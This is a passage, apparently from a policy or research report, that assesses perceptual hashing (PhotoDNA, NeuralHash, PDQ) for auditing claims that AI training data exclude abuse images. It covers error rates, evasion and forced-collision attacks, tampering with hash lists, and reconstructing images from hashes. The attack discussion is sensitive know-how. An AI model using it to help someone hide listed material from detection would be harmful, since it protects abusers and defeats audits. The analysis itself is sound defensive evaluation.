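The NeuralHash miss rates are slightly uncertain. The paper reports 1,559 correct matches out of 4,629 for unblurred faces, which is a miss rate of 66.3% rather than 64.7%. Counting only identical hashes may also understate how many copies NeuralHash would find in use. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read Apple's documents as allowing near matches too, which would catch more copies but also produce more false matches.

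Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results, acknowledged the problems and was looking for solutions. It had already replaced NeuralHash on Macs with a new version around the end of 2023, without explanation. The new version again produced 12 false matches on unblurred faces, and more than 1,000 on heavily blurred ones. The researchers report "constructive discussions" with Microsoft. They also confirm that their PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use, since leaked code might have been out of date.

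Neither company's response settles how the functions perform on abuse images. The researchers asked organisations with access to such images for help but had received no positive reply when they submitted the paper. They acknowledge that CelebA is narrow, with mostly frontal portraits and more than 70% white faces. They also acknowledge that error rates on real abuse images may be somewhat lower.

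### Earlier studies found almost no false matches

Steinebach, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, tested PhotoDNA on two collections of photographs and found no false match below a distance of 200. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found their first false match at 144 and say this contradicts Steinebach's result, but the difference in scale between the tests is enough to explain the discrepancy.

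Steinebach compared 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses with one another, which makes about two million pairs, and 600 randomly chosen photographs with a collection of 160,000, which makes another 96 million. CelebA's 202,599 pictures form about 20.5 billion pairs, some 200 times as many. Even if Steinebach's pictures had been as prone to false matches as these celebrity portraits, he most likely would have seen none, because the rate that the Leuven researchers measured for a distance of 175 implies only about 0.15 false matches in all his comparisons. He warned that his experiments were minimal compared with practical use, and that a real system might need a lower threshold.

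The computer-vision company Roboflow had already found two pairs of different pictures with identical NeuralHash hashes a day after news broke that researchers had extracted the function. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's claim to be the first to show such natural collisions in NeuralHash is therefore wrong. Roboflow searched 1,431,168 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs of animals, objects and scenes. Those pictures form about a trillion pairs, so the collision rate was around 2 × 10⁻¹² per pair. On unblurred faces, the rate was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 300 times higher.

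At ImageNet's rate, the set of photographs without people would produce only about 0.04 NeuralHash matches on average. Finding none there doesn't show that false matches happen only with faces.

### Do the results refute the claims?

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA misses its target error rate of one in 50 billion by many orders of magnitude, but whether it does depends on what the rate measures.

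If it counts comparisons between two hashes, the rate at a distance of 150 was

1 ÷ 20,500,000,000 ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹¹,

or one in 20.5 billion. This is compatible with the claim. A function with a true rate of one in 50 billion would produce at least one false match in so many comparisons about a third of the time. At 175 the rate was 32 times higher, about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ or one in 640 million, and chance can't explain that.

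If the rate counts images, as the wording of the 2008 requirement suggests, each image must be compared with every hash on the list. At the measured rates, a scan against a million hashes would wrongly flag about one face in 20,500 at a distance of 150 and one in 640 at 175. Both are millions of times the target or more. At the stricter threshold, the claim therefore holds only if the rate counts individual comparisons, and that rate is of little use to anyone who wants to know how many images a scan will wrongly flag.

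The researchers based their own large-scale figures on how long an ideal hash would be if it produced as many false matches as they had seen. NeuralHash's 96 bits performed like about 31 ideal bits on unblurred faces. PhotoDNA's 1152 bits performed like 34 at a distance threshold of 150 and 29 at 175, partly because a threshold deliberately treats many different hashes as equivalent. From this they estimate that in a collection of 100 million faces, 5.5% of pictures would share a NeuralHash with a different picture. For PhotoDNA, 0.5% would have a false match at 150 and 16% at 175.

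These percentages grow with the collection because the calculation compares every picture with every other. In a scan against a hash list, a picture's chance of a false match depends on the length of the list, not on the number of pictures scanned. For a list of a million hashes, the relevant estimates are those for a collection of a million, 0.005% and 0.16%.

Apple's account-level claim is harder to test this way because it also relies on the 30-match rule and human review. But it assumes at worst one false match per million pictures, and the researchers' rate for unblurred faces would give about one per 1,700 against a million listed hashes. Apple's own test found three false matches in 100 million photographs. That test is a better guide to ordinary photo libraries than celebrity portraits are because it used NCMEC's real collection, but its weakness is that Apple ran it alone.

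### False matches in a large scan

The rates per comparison make it possible to estimate the work that a scan of training data would create. Suppose a developer compares a billion pictures with a million listed PhotoDNA hashes. That makes 10¹⁵ comparisons, and the expected numbers of false matches are

10¹⁵ × 4.9 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 49,000 at a distance of 150, and

10¹⁵ × 1.56 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 1.6 million at a distance of 175.

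The higher number is of the same order as the 1.1 million flags that Amazon's scan produced in 2025.

Both estimates assume that every picture, whether scanned or listed, resembles a celebrity portrait. Web data also contain landscapes, product photographs and screenshots, so the real numbers are probably lower, but it is unclear by how much. PhotoDNA produced no false matches among photographs without people, but this only rules out, with 95% confidence, rates above about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A rate at that limit would still produce about 150,000 false matches in this scan.

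NeuralHash has more measurements, and they vary widely. The same scan would produce about 585,000 false matches at the rate measured on faces and about 2,000 at the rate measured on ImageNet. At the rate Apple measured against NCMEC's hashes, it would produce about 30 per billion pictures. An accuracy figure for a hash function is therefore meaningful only if it comes with the kind of picture and the length of the hash list.

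Large platforms report few wrong flags. According to the European Commission, Google's reviewers failed to confirm 10 of the 1,834 items that hash matching flagged in the EU in 2024, or 0.54%. Meta restored about 1,800 of 1.5 million items after appeals, or 0.12%. Meta's figure is a share of the items it acted on, and it leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider it in line with their own estimates, but those are shares of all pictures in a collection, so the figures aren't comparable.

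### What a higher threshold buys

In the test on faces, raising PhotoDNA's threshold from 150 to 175 caught 294 more near-duplicates and added 31 false matches, which looks like a good trade-off.

Raising the threshold from 150 to 175 looks much worse in a large scan for rare material. Suppose the billion pictures contain 1,000 altered copies of listed images, and PhotoDNA misses them at the same rates as it missed near-duplicates in CelebA. The scan would find 759 of them at 150 and 822 at 175. Those 63 extra copies would come with about 1.5 million extra false matches, or about 24,000 per copy. A developer cleaning its data might accept that and delete everything flagged, as Amazon did, but a verifier who has to confirm each match probably could not.

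### What counts as a missed copy

PhotoDNA's 24.1% miss rate on near-duplicates is the most worrying finding for exclusion claims, and also the most open to interpretation. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel count two pictures as near-duplicates if they look nearly identical to a person. Their examples include the same photograph with a different filter, but also two separate photographs, perhaps taken moments apart, of a person in a "very close pose".

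A hash list is meant to find copies of the listed pictures, so missing a different photograph from the same session is arguably not an error. Apart from one pair that turned out to be colour and black-and-white versions of the same photograph, Steinebach's closest matches came from series of shots of one scene, and he discussed these as collisions. The same pair of pictures could therefore count as a missed copy in one study and a false match in the other.

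The Leuven paper doesn't break down the 4,629 near-duplicates by type. PhotoDNA's miss rate for true copies could be close to 24% if few of the missed near-duplicates were separate photographs, or far below that if most were.

Steinebach avoided the problem by making the copies himself. He shrank the 2,000 cheerleader photographs to 400 pixels on the longer side, altered them in set ways, and checked whether PhotoDNA still matched each copy to its original.

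| Alteration | Missed at distance 150 | Missed at distance 175 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong JPEG compression | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Resized to 200 pixels | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 4 rows and columns cut off | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| 9 rows and columns cut off | 83.6% | 44.1% |
| 19 rows and columns cut off | 100% | 100% |

PhotoDNA meets or nearly meets the 99% requirement for compression and resizing, but falls far short of it for modest cropping. This is because its first step, according to Steinebach's reconstruction, shrinks every picture to 26 by 26 pixels. Resizing therefore has little effect, but cutting nine columns off a 400-pixel-wide picture shifts its contents by more than half a pixel in the shrunken version, which moves edges from one part of the grid to another.

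The same cut matters less in a larger picture. Steinebach repeated it on 40,000 photographs, most of them 640 pixels long. His counts imply that PhotoDNA missed 13% of the copies at a distance threshold of 150 and 5% at 175.

These results make the 24% less surprising. Pictures that have circulated on the web often have slightly different borders, and a set of near-duplicates that includes some cropped copies could produce such a rate even if it contained no separate photographs. Earlier claims of more than 99% recognition were right for the alterations tested, but they don't extend to copies in general. The version Steinebach tested also detected mirrored and rotated copies poorly. In 2023, Microsoft announced an update that it says detects them better.

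### Why missed copies matter more for an exclusion claim

A false match creates work, but someone with lawful access to the picture can look at it and dismiss the match. After that, the match has no effect on whether the claim is true. A missed copy produces no flag, so nobody knows to look for it, and the scan results don't show how many copies were missed.

How much a scan without matches proves also depends on how many copies might be there. Take the 24.1% miss rate at face value. If a dataset contains exactly one altered copy of a listed image, the scan misses it about one time in four. If it contains three copies, each altered independently, the chance of missing them all is

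0.241 × 0.241 × 0.241 ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4%. A scan with no matches is thus strong evidence against a dataset with many listed images in it and weak evidence against a dataset with one. An exclusion claim, taken literally, denies even the one.

Finding some of the copies is enough to disprove a claim, but cleaning the data requires finding all of them. With three independently altered copies, the scan would find at least one 98.6% of the time but all three only 44% of the time. A developer that deleted the matches and then declared the dataset clean would be wrong in more than half of such cases.

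The figure of 1.4% is also optimistic, because copies on the web are often copies of one another. If someone crops a picture and others repost the cropped version, the reposts all have nearly the same hash. A scan will usually catch all of them or miss all of them, so three such copies are little easier to detect than one.

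## Do perceptual hashes hold up against deliberate deception?

The error rates above are for ordinary pictures and edits. Someone who wants to defeat the check can look for the changes that a hash function handles worst, so a low error rate on ordinary copies is weak evidence of how well the function will handle deliberate deception.

### Who controls what in an audit

Most research on this kind of deception concerns content moderation, where an uploader tries to get a banned picture past a platform. The platform chooses the hash function, sets the threshold, holds the hash list and runs the comparison. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assumes this division of roles. The attacker controls only the submitted picture and can't change the function, the threshold or the defence.

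In an audit of training data, the developer under suspicion holds the data and may compute the hashes itself, which requires access to the hash function. Ofcom notes that a platform can often detect attacks when it computes hashes on its own servers, but that countermeasures are much harder when the function runs on the user's device. A developer that hashes its own data is in the same position as that user. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report on ways to authenticate media (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), lists possible attacks, including tampering with the software so that it sends a wrong hash to the database.

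A developer that can submit false hashes doesn't need to alter any pictures. The hash function's resistance to attack therefore matters against a dishonest developer only once the verifier has secured the hash computation against tampering.

People who share abuse images also have a reason to alter them, to get them past platforms' filters, and a web crawler may collect the altered copies. An honest developer could then pass the check and unknowingly make a false claim that its training data excludes those images.

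### False clean results and false alarms

Evasion means altering content on purpose so that its hash no longer matches. It produces a false clean result, in which the scan finds no match even though the data contains a listed picture. A scan that misses one copy by accident may still catch another, but someone who can hide one copy on purpose can probably hide the others too.

In a forced collision, someone alters harmless content so that its hash matches a listed item. This adds false alarms, and with enough of them, a developer could plausibly dismiss a real match as another mistake. Amazon's 2025 scan already produced about 250 wrong flags for each correct one, apparently without anyone trying to cause false matches. An outsider could also use forced collisions to hurt an honest developer by publishing the altered pictures where the developer's crawler would find them.

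Young and colleagues recommend human review as a safeguard against forced collisions. These collisions are therefore most harmful when the verifier isn't allowed to see the data or when there are too many flags to review.

### What the tests found

*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf et al., 2021) found that NeuralHash resisted neither evasion nor forced collisions. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar et al., 2024) found that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash all resisted forced collisions. It also found that PDQ resisted evasion, NeuralHash mostly did, and PhotoDNA often did not. Sun and colleagues tested eight neural-network functions, including NeuralHash, and found that none resisted evasion by an attacker with full knowledge of the function.

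Madden and colleagues say their results show "notable robustness", which is too generous to PhotoDNA. They argue that earlier researchers reached more pessimistic conclusions because they set no realistic limits on how many attempts an attacker could make or how much the picture could change. Such limits are reasonable for someone uploading to a platform, but less so for a developer who has their own copy of the function and can try as often as they like. The attackers in the study also did not know how the functions worked internally.

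In 2022, Ofcom found little evidence on whether attacks shown in the laboratory would work at scale in real systems. That is a fair reason for platforms not to be alarmed, but an attack on an exclusion claim doesn't have to work at scale, because a single listed picture in the training data makes the claim false.

Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprinting is "not a viable path to high-confidence validation", though they still consider it useful for manual forensic work. They asked whether a match can establish where a picture came from. A claim that a model was not trained on a picture relies instead on the absence of a match, which may be easier to fake. In tests by Madden and colleagues, altering an image to avoid a match sometimes worked, but forcing different images to match never did.

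### Wrong or planted entries in a hash list

A deceiver could also attack the list. According to Ofcom, someone could delete entries, add items that don't belong, or alter a genuine item before it is listed so that its hash matches an unrelated, harmless picture. Deletions lead to false clean results, and the other two attacks lead to false accusations. A planted entry could also make the scan search for material unrelated to the stated purpose, such as a political image.

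Outsiders can rarely check for any of this, and the best evidence comes from a 2023 audit of NCMEC's list. The audit covered 213,037 images and 325,885 videos, according to Concentrix, the content-moderation company that NCMEC hired for it. Moderators from Concentrix and from Webhelp, a company that merged with it, reviewed the files separately. NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images* reports that they confirmed 99.99% of the files as CSAM, which leaves roughly 54 of the 538,922 unconfirmed.

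This is strong evidence that wrong entries were rare on NCMEC's list at the time, although the moderators used NCMEC's own review system and protocols. This kind of audit can't show whether someone has deleted entries, because reviewers see only what remains. It could also miss genuine abuse material that someone altered before listing so that its hash also matched a harmless picture. A reviewer would see real abuse material and confirm the entry, and no one would discover the problem until they looked at the harmless picture after a match.

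Young and colleagues recommend access controls, logs and backups to protect the list. These measures help the organisation that keeps the list, but a developer or a member of the public still has to trust that organisation.

### What CertPHash guarantees

A test can show that particular attacks failed, but someone may later find one that works. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change below a given size can succeed. In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented what they describe as the first perceptual hash with such certificates.

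CertPHash is a neural network that learns to imitate an existing hash function such as PhotoDNA or PDQ. During training, the software calculates the farthest a picture's hash could move if every pixel changed by up to a set amount. It then adjusts the network to reduce that distance while keeping the hashes of different pictures apart.

After training, the software checks each test picture by passing ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that multiplies its input by 2, then 3, then 4, and replaces negative results with 0 between steps. Suppose the input lies between −1 and 2.

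- Multiplying by 2 gives a range of −2 to 4, which becomes 0 to 4.
- Multiplying by 3 gives 0 to 12.
- Multiplying by 4 gives 0 to 48.

No input in the starting range can produce an output above 48. For a real picture x, the software uses such ranges to prove that

d(H(x), H(x + δ)) ≤ t

for every change δ that moves no pixel value by more than a limit ε. If the proof succeeds, no change within the limit can make the altered picture stop matching the original.

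The largest limit they tested was 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the full range. With a version trained on PhotoDNA hashes, they certified 100% of their test photographs, all shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, against evasion within this limit. For a network trained against simulated attacks, a more common defence, the figure was 0.01%. The software couldn't rule out evasion for the other 99.99% of photographs, but that doesn't mean an attacker could have succeeded with all of them.

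Yang and colleagues' result for forced collisions is narrower. They certified about 95% of images, but only for handwritten digits, because the calculation was too demanding for the larger network they used on photographs. They also compared the test images only with one another. Attacks that changed photographs by more than the certificate covers achieved evasion about 1% of the time and forced collisions about 19% of the time. On a network without the special training, both kinds of attack succeeded roughly 90% of the time.

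### Why the certificate doesn't cover crops

The certificate limits how much the value at each position in the picture can change. Cropping moves the contents to new positions. Take a row of pixels that runs from black to white:

```
 Before the crop     0    0    0  255  255
 After the crop      0    0  255  255
```

Cutting off the first pixel moves the remaining pixels one place to the left. The third position changes from 0 to 255, about 32 times the certified limit, although a person would barely notice the difference. A redrawn picture can differ even more, because it may show the same scene without keeping any of the original pixel values.

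A change outside the limit doesn't necessarily defeat the hash. In the earlier average-hash example, adding 20 to every pixel also exceeded the limit of 8 but left the hash unchanged. Yang and colleagues found that CertPHash recognised light crops very well and crops to half the width and height less well. These measurements cover only the crops they tested and don't guarantee the same results for others. The certificates for Sun and colleagues' own defence have the same limitation.

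### The cost in accuracy

In their own tests, Yang and colleagues found no loss of accuracy. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a picture and its altered copy have closer hashes than two different pictures do. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over 16 kinds of ordinary edit, CertPHash scored 0.98, PhotoDNA 0.93 and PDQ 0.92. But these scores are for a version trained for changes of only 1/255. In the certification tests, training at that level let them certify 79.5% of photographs at 8/255, rather than 100%.

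ROC-AUC also doesn't show how many unrelated pictures match at the threshold in use. When Sun and colleagues tested two versions of CertPHash, the one based on PhotoDNA matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs and the one based on PDQ matched 100%. Even at 5.9%, a picture checked against a million unrelated hashes would falsely match about 59,000 of them. A function that matches every pair is hard to evade with a small change, but its matches don't show whether two pictures are related.

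A measurement in Jiang, Sun and colleagues, in *RD-PHash*, may explain the 100%. They calculated the entropy of each bit, which is 1 if the bit is evenly split between 0 and 1 across pictures and 0 if it never changes. Ordinary PDQ averaged 1.00, while two CertPHash versions of PDQ averaged 0.50 and 0.43. A bit that is 1 with probability p differs between two unrelated pictures with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than half its entropy. At an average entropy of 0.50, two unrelated hashes therefore differ on average in at most

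256 × 0.50 ÷ 2 = 64 bits,

compared with about 128 for ordinary PDQ. Yang and colleagues count PDQ hashes as a match if they differ in up to 90 bits, three times the distance that PDQ's makers treat as a confident match. At that threshold, a typical unrelated pair would match.

These criticisms come from overlapping teams with competing defences to promote, and Yang and colleagues had certified their PDQ version only on handwritten digits. Even so, the results are bad enough to require measuring CertPHash's false matches on realistic data before using it for a large scan.

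### Defences that keep the existing function

Jiang and colleagues modify PDQ to make its bits more similar in how hard they are to change. They report that attacks flipped up to 71% fewer bits, while the hash kept its full capacity. The method needs no training, but it has no certificate, and its hashes don't match those in existing PDQ lists.

Sun and colleagues change how pictures are compared without changing the hash function. Their system, DualShield, compares two pictures many times, adding random noise to both each time, and takes the majority result. It also makes a slight protective change to each original before publication. Across the eight functions, the two measures together cut the success rate of fully informed attackers from 98.6% to 11.8%.

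Much of that gain is unavailable for a list of abuse images, because the originals are already in circulation and it is too late to protect them before publication. With the noisy comparisons alone, attackers succeeded 43.8% of the time. These comparisons also require hashes of noisy versions of the listed picture, which only someone with the original file can compute.

### A secret function or a public one

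According to Ofcom, perceptual hashing resists attack best when every component is secret, but public scrutiny could reduce its errors and make people more willing to accept it. Tests by Sun and colleagues suggest how much secrecy can help. With no added defence in place, attackers with full knowledge of a hash function succeeded 98.6% of the time, compared with 20.6% for attackers without access to its internal workings.

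Secret hash functions also leak, as NeuralHash and PhotoDNA both did. Ofcom says that someone who can submit pictures and see their hashes may be able to infer how a function works.

If the developer computes the hashes for an audit, it must have the hash function, so keeping the function secret mainly excludes the researchers and members of the public who might check the developer's work. Madden and colleagues note that Microsoft requires PhotoDNA users to sign non-disclosure agreements. If a developer said it had run PhotoDNA correctly, an outsider without a licence would have no authorised way to recompute even one hash. The verifier could instead keep the function secret from the developer, but it would then need access to the data to hash the files itself, and everyone else would have to trust the verifier.

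With a public function such as PDQ, anyone who has the data can recompute the hashes, but a dishonest developer can also test its pictures against the function before the audit. Keeping the hash list secret helps prevent forced collisions, because an attacker needs a listed hash or picture to target. Secrecy does little to prevent evasion, because anyone who has a listed picture can compute its hash.

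Singhi, Gupta and Struppek (2025) present DINOHash, an open-source function trained to resist attack, as both auditable and robust. But when Sun and colleagues tested it, fully informed attackers evaded it every time. Adding the DualShield defence reduced their success rate to 14%.

Young and colleagues suggest changing the hash function as one way to limit the damage when someone reverse-engineers it. For a verifier, each change would mean rehashing the listed material from the original files, and then rehashing the developer's whole collection.

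## What does a hash reveal about the content behind it?

In an audit with perceptual hashes, usually either the developer gives the verifier hashes of its training data, or the verifier gives the developer its hash list. This is safe only if the hashes reveal little about the pictures. Athalye's *Inverting PhotoDNA* quotes Microsoft's assurance that nobody can turn a PhotoDNA hash back into a picture. Researchers have since recovered rough pictures from PhotoDNA hashes, though they disagree about how much these pictures reveal.

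### Why "non-invertible" means less for a perceptual hash

Inversion means recovering an image, or facts about it, from its hash. No hash contains the whole image, because the function discards most of the information and many images share each hash. Cryptographic hashes add further protection through the avalanche effect. A nearly correct guess gives a hash no closer to the target than a random guess does, so someone searching for the image can't tell whether they are getting closer.

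A perceptual hash reveals something about its picture by design, since nearby hashes usually mean similar pictures. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say a perceptual hash function should, among other things, prevent anyone from inferring meaningful information about a picture from its hash. No function that supports matching can strictly meet this requirement, because learning that an unseen picture closely resembles a known one is already meaningful.

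*Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (Bhatia and Meng, 2022) describes an ideal function that would reveal very little about a picture. It would give similar pictures the same hash and every other picture a random-looking one. No function can do this for all pictures. A photograph of a French horn could be turned into a photograph of a church in a thousand steps, each too small to notice. If no step changed the hash, the horn and the church would have the same one, so the hash has to change somewhere between two pictures that look the same.

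NeuralHash leaks information about a picture because its hashes change gradually as the picture changes, which also lets it tolerate small edits. When Bhatia and Meng blended pairs of pictures, the similarity between the blend's hash and each original's hash rose and fell roughly in proportion to that original's share of the blend. They also produced pictures with hashes close to a chosen target hash, and these often resembled the picture behind the target in colour and shape.

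Running each perceptual hash through a cryptographic hash function would hide the distances, but then only identical perceptual hashes would match. In the test on celebrity faces, NeuralHash missed about 65% of near-duplicates when only identical hashes counted as matches, so this protection makes matching much less robust.

Madden and colleagues suggest flipping some of the bits at random instead. Flipping 10% of a PDQ hash changes about 26 bits, which is most of the 30-bit difference that PDQ's makers allow for a confident match. On varied photographs, this much noise didn't measurably change how closely reconstructions from PDQ hashes resembled the originals, but it visibly changed portraits reconstructed from PhotoDNA hashes.

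### How much a hash can hold

A hash's length limits how much information it can carry. NeuralHash's 96 bits take up 12 bytes, the same as twelve letters of plain text, and can distinguish at most 2⁹⁶ pictures, or about 8 × 10²⁸. PhotoDNA's 1,152 bits take up 144 bytes and can distinguish at most 2¹¹⁵², or about 6 × 10³⁴⁶.

Both are tiny compared with a photograph. NeuralHash starts from a picture of 360 by 360 pixels with three colour values each. At 8 bits per value, that is

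360 × 360 × 3 × 8 = 3,110,400 bits,

so the hash has one bit for every 32,400 in the picture. PhotoDNA, by Steinebach's account, first shrinks the picture to 26 by 26 grey pixels. That small picture has 5,408 bits at 8 bits per pixel, and the hash is about a fifth as long. All colour and all finer detail disappear before PhotoDNA computes the hash. If a reconstruction shows red hair or individual eyelashes, the software that made it has filled them in from what such pictures usually look like.

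*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) gives a mathematical account of this effect. The paper is about what a trained model reveals about its training pictures, but part of the reasoning applies to any release of information. The accuracy of a reconstruction depends on how many bits someone receives and how much they already know about that kind of picture. In one test on celebrity portraits, releasing only 8 bits per picture, enough to select one of 256 averaged portraits, reduced the typical error by about 35% compared with always guessing the average face. A similar number of bits from a noisy training step reduced it by only 23%, because those bits were less useful for drawing a face. The length of a hash is likewise only an upper limit on what it reveals, since its designers chose the bits for matching pictures rather than redrawing them.

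Identifying a picture takes far fewer bits than storing it. Thirty-three bits are enough to give each of the 5.8 billion links in LAION-5B its own number. Even a 96-bit hash is long enough for that, although it is much too short to store a picture.

### Rebuilding a rough image

Wang, Palangi and colleagues observed in *RevHashNet*, an early study of reconstruction, that image hashing was reputed to be irreversible but few people had checked. Athalye tested the claim for PhotoDNA with a neural network that turns a hash into a 100-by-100-pixel image. The network recovered rough body shapes and faces, which Athalye calls "thumbnail-quality reproductions". It worked best when trained on the same kind of image as the one being reconstructed. A network trained only on faces tended to produce faces whatever image the hash came from.

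In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) extended hash inversion to PDQ and NeuralHash, using celebrity portraits and inexpensive hardware. Their reconstructions showed hair length, face shape and some of the background. They judged the PhotoDNA results the best and suggested that its longer hash might be the reason.

Madden and colleagues concluded the opposite, that hashes protect privacy sufficiently. They measured structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for pictures that share no structure.

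| Function | Length | Handwritten digits | Celebrity faces | Varied photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 1,152 bits | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| PDQ | 256 bits | Not reported | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| NeuralHash | 96 bits | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The scores fall as the hashes get shorter and the pictures more varied. Madden and colleagues describe the digits and faces reconstructed from PhotoDNA hashes as partial successes and all other reconstructions as failures. Even the best reconstructed faces were too vague to match to the right person.

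### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a successful reconstruction. Hawkes and colleagues count a reconstruction as a leak if it shows someone's hair and the shape of their face, while Madden and colleagues ask whether it identifies the person. A blurry portrait could meet the first standard but not the second.

Hawkes and colleagues also overstate their numerical results, which are weaker evidence than the pictures in their paper. They hashed each reconstruction and its original and counted the share of bits that agreed. For reconstructions from PDQ hashes, compared using PDQ, the average was 54.8%, or about 140 of 256 bits. They argue that even a score of 50% means half of the image's features are correct, but two unrelated pictures would agree on about 128 bits, or 50%, by chance.

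Madden and colleagues, in turn, are too dismissive of Athalye's result. They attribute it to testing only celebrity faces, but Athalye also tested everyday scenes and a mixed collection, and showed five randomly chosen examples as well as the hand-picked ones. Their own failure on varied photographs shows the limits of one network, which they designed to learn from little data, and another network might do better.

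Newer work supports the view that PhotoDNA leaks the layout of a picture. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) mathematically described a function that gave the same hashes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images, and used it to recover the rough shapes of pictures from their hashes. Because the shapes came from the mathematics of the function, they are harder to dismiss as typical faces that a network had memorised. According to the news site CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the paper's attacks affect the version in use, but the article doesn't say whether the reconstruction is one of them.

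Microsoft's claim that a hash can't be used to recreate an image is therefore false for PhotoDNA if a rough image counts. But none of these studies identified a stranger from a reconstruction. For PDQ and NeuralHash, the evidence of useful reconstruction comes from portraits, which already look much alike.

### Inferring a category

Someone may also want to know only what kind of picture a hash came from. Struppek and colleagues trained software to predict this from NeuralHash values alone. With 1,000 possible classes, its top prediction was correct 4.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. With 85 broader categories, its top prediction was correct 8.8% of the time (1.2% by chance), and the correct category was among its top ten 39% of the time (12% by chance).

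The success rate of up to 52% that other papers often quote is for the easiest class, pictures of websites, and the easiest broad category, mosquito nets. The next best class, pandas, reached 36%. A single NeuralHash value is weak evidence of what a typical picture shows.

Athalye mentions a 2019 study by Nadeem and colleagues, done with Microsoft, that found PhotoDNA resistant to this kind of classification. If so, PhotoDNA may leak less about a picture's subject even though it leaks the most about its layout. This may be because PhotoDNA records the strength of edges in each part of the picture, while NeuralHash uses a neural network trained to pick out visual features. Madden and colleagues tested only reconstruction, so their reassuring result about privacy doesn't cover whether a hash reveals a picture's category.

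Weak evidence from individual hashes adds up over a large collection. Suppose the software recognises 52% of website screenshots and wrongly flags 0.5% of other pictures (the second figure is an assumption). In a collection of a million hashes, it would flag about 56,500 if 10% were screenshots and about 10,150 if 1% were. Nearly half of the flags in the 1% collection would be wrong, but the totals would still show which collection had more screenshots. Struppek and colleagues similarly warn about large sets of hashes from one user.

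A learned hash function can also leak information about its training data. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing*, produced images resembling a function's private training data by querying the function, without having any hashes of that data. A verifier that trained its own function on abuse images would therefore have to protect the function as well as the hash list.

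### Confirming a guess

The simplest leak is that someone who has a picture can check whether it is in a collection, without reconstructing anything from the hashes. They compute the picture's hash and look for a match among the collection's hashes, just as the verifier does in an audit. If hashes are openly comparable, anyone with the hash function can test any picture they have, and a change that stopped them would also stop the verifier. Cryptographic hashes allow the same test, but only with an exact copy of the file, whereas a resized copy or a screenshot may be enough to match a perceptual hash.

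Comparing a picture's hash with a set of hashes can be a quite reliable way to test whether the picture is in the set. At the false-match rates measured on celebrity faces, comparing one picture with a billion PhotoDNA hashes would produce about 0.05 false matches on average with a distance threshold of 150, and about 1.6 with a threshold of 175. A person testing a guess can choose the stricter threshold. Finding no match is weaker evidence that the picture is absent, because PhotoDNA misses some altered copies.

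A more specialised design doesn't remove the problem. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ₁-Distance Predicates* (2025) presents hashes for testing whether two pictures are within a set distance of each other. According to the paper, the comparison can reveal how much the pictures differ at each pixel. Someone who had one picture could therefore learn a great deal about the other.

Keeping the function secret would limit who can test guesses, but PDQ is public and PhotoDNA's code has leaked. The other option is to control who can compare the hashes. Private matching does this with cryptography or protected hardware, so that neither party sees the other's full set.

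### What hashes of training data could expose

If a developer published the hashes of its training pictures, a competitor could hash its own crawl of the web and see which pictures the developer had used. With enough matches, it could work out which sites the developer favoured and how it filtered them, without inverting any hashes. Photo licensing agencies could look for their own works the same way. Copyright owners might welcome this, but a developer with a confidential licensing deal might object.

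For private people, the harm from a match depends on the dataset. A match showing that someone's holiday photo was in a general web crawl reveals little. If the dataset contains only pictures of patients with a particular skin disease, a match reveals a diagnosis. Whoever tests for a match needs the picture or a near copy, since another photograph of the same patient probably wouldn't match.

Reconstruction is a greater concern for pictures with a standard layout. Digits and faces were easier to reconstruct than varied photographs, and medical scans and identity photos also have standard layouts. These studies didn't test scans, but the results for varied photographs may not apply to them.

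Take It Down, an NCMEC service, lets people report sexual images of themselves taken before they were 18. The user's device computes a PDQ hash, and only the hash leaves the device. In 2023 the service received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 hashes, according to Hawkes and colleagues. It told users that nobody could recreate their images from the hashes. Hawkes and colleagues call this "fundamentally wrong" and say that people should treat such hashes almost as carefully as the original images. They wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 and had received no reply when they published.

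The warning is a reasonable precaution, but the PDQ reconstructions came from portraits, and the paper didn't test intimate images. The paper also suggests that users report only images that are already online or that they have serious reason to think will soon appear, because reporting others exposes a hash that might never have been needed. But someone who followed this advice and misjudged the risk would lose the chance to block the image before it spread.

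### What a published hash list could expose

Publishing a hash list of hazardous material would let outsiders check a developer's scan, but it would also help people who want the material. Someone with a large unsorted collection of pictures could compare it with the list and pick out the illegal ones. Ofcom notes that image search engines already keep databases of perceptual hashes with the web addresses where the pictures appeared. Anyone with such a database, built with the same hash function as the list, could look up where the listed material appeared. LAION faced a similar risk when it removed links from its dataset, and it hid them among millions of others.

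The same would apply to a list of hazardous technical diagrams. A person who couldn't tell a dangerous diagram from a harmless one could use the list to find out which ones experts considered worth banning. People who already had a listed diagram could check whether a scan would catch it, which would help them evade detection.

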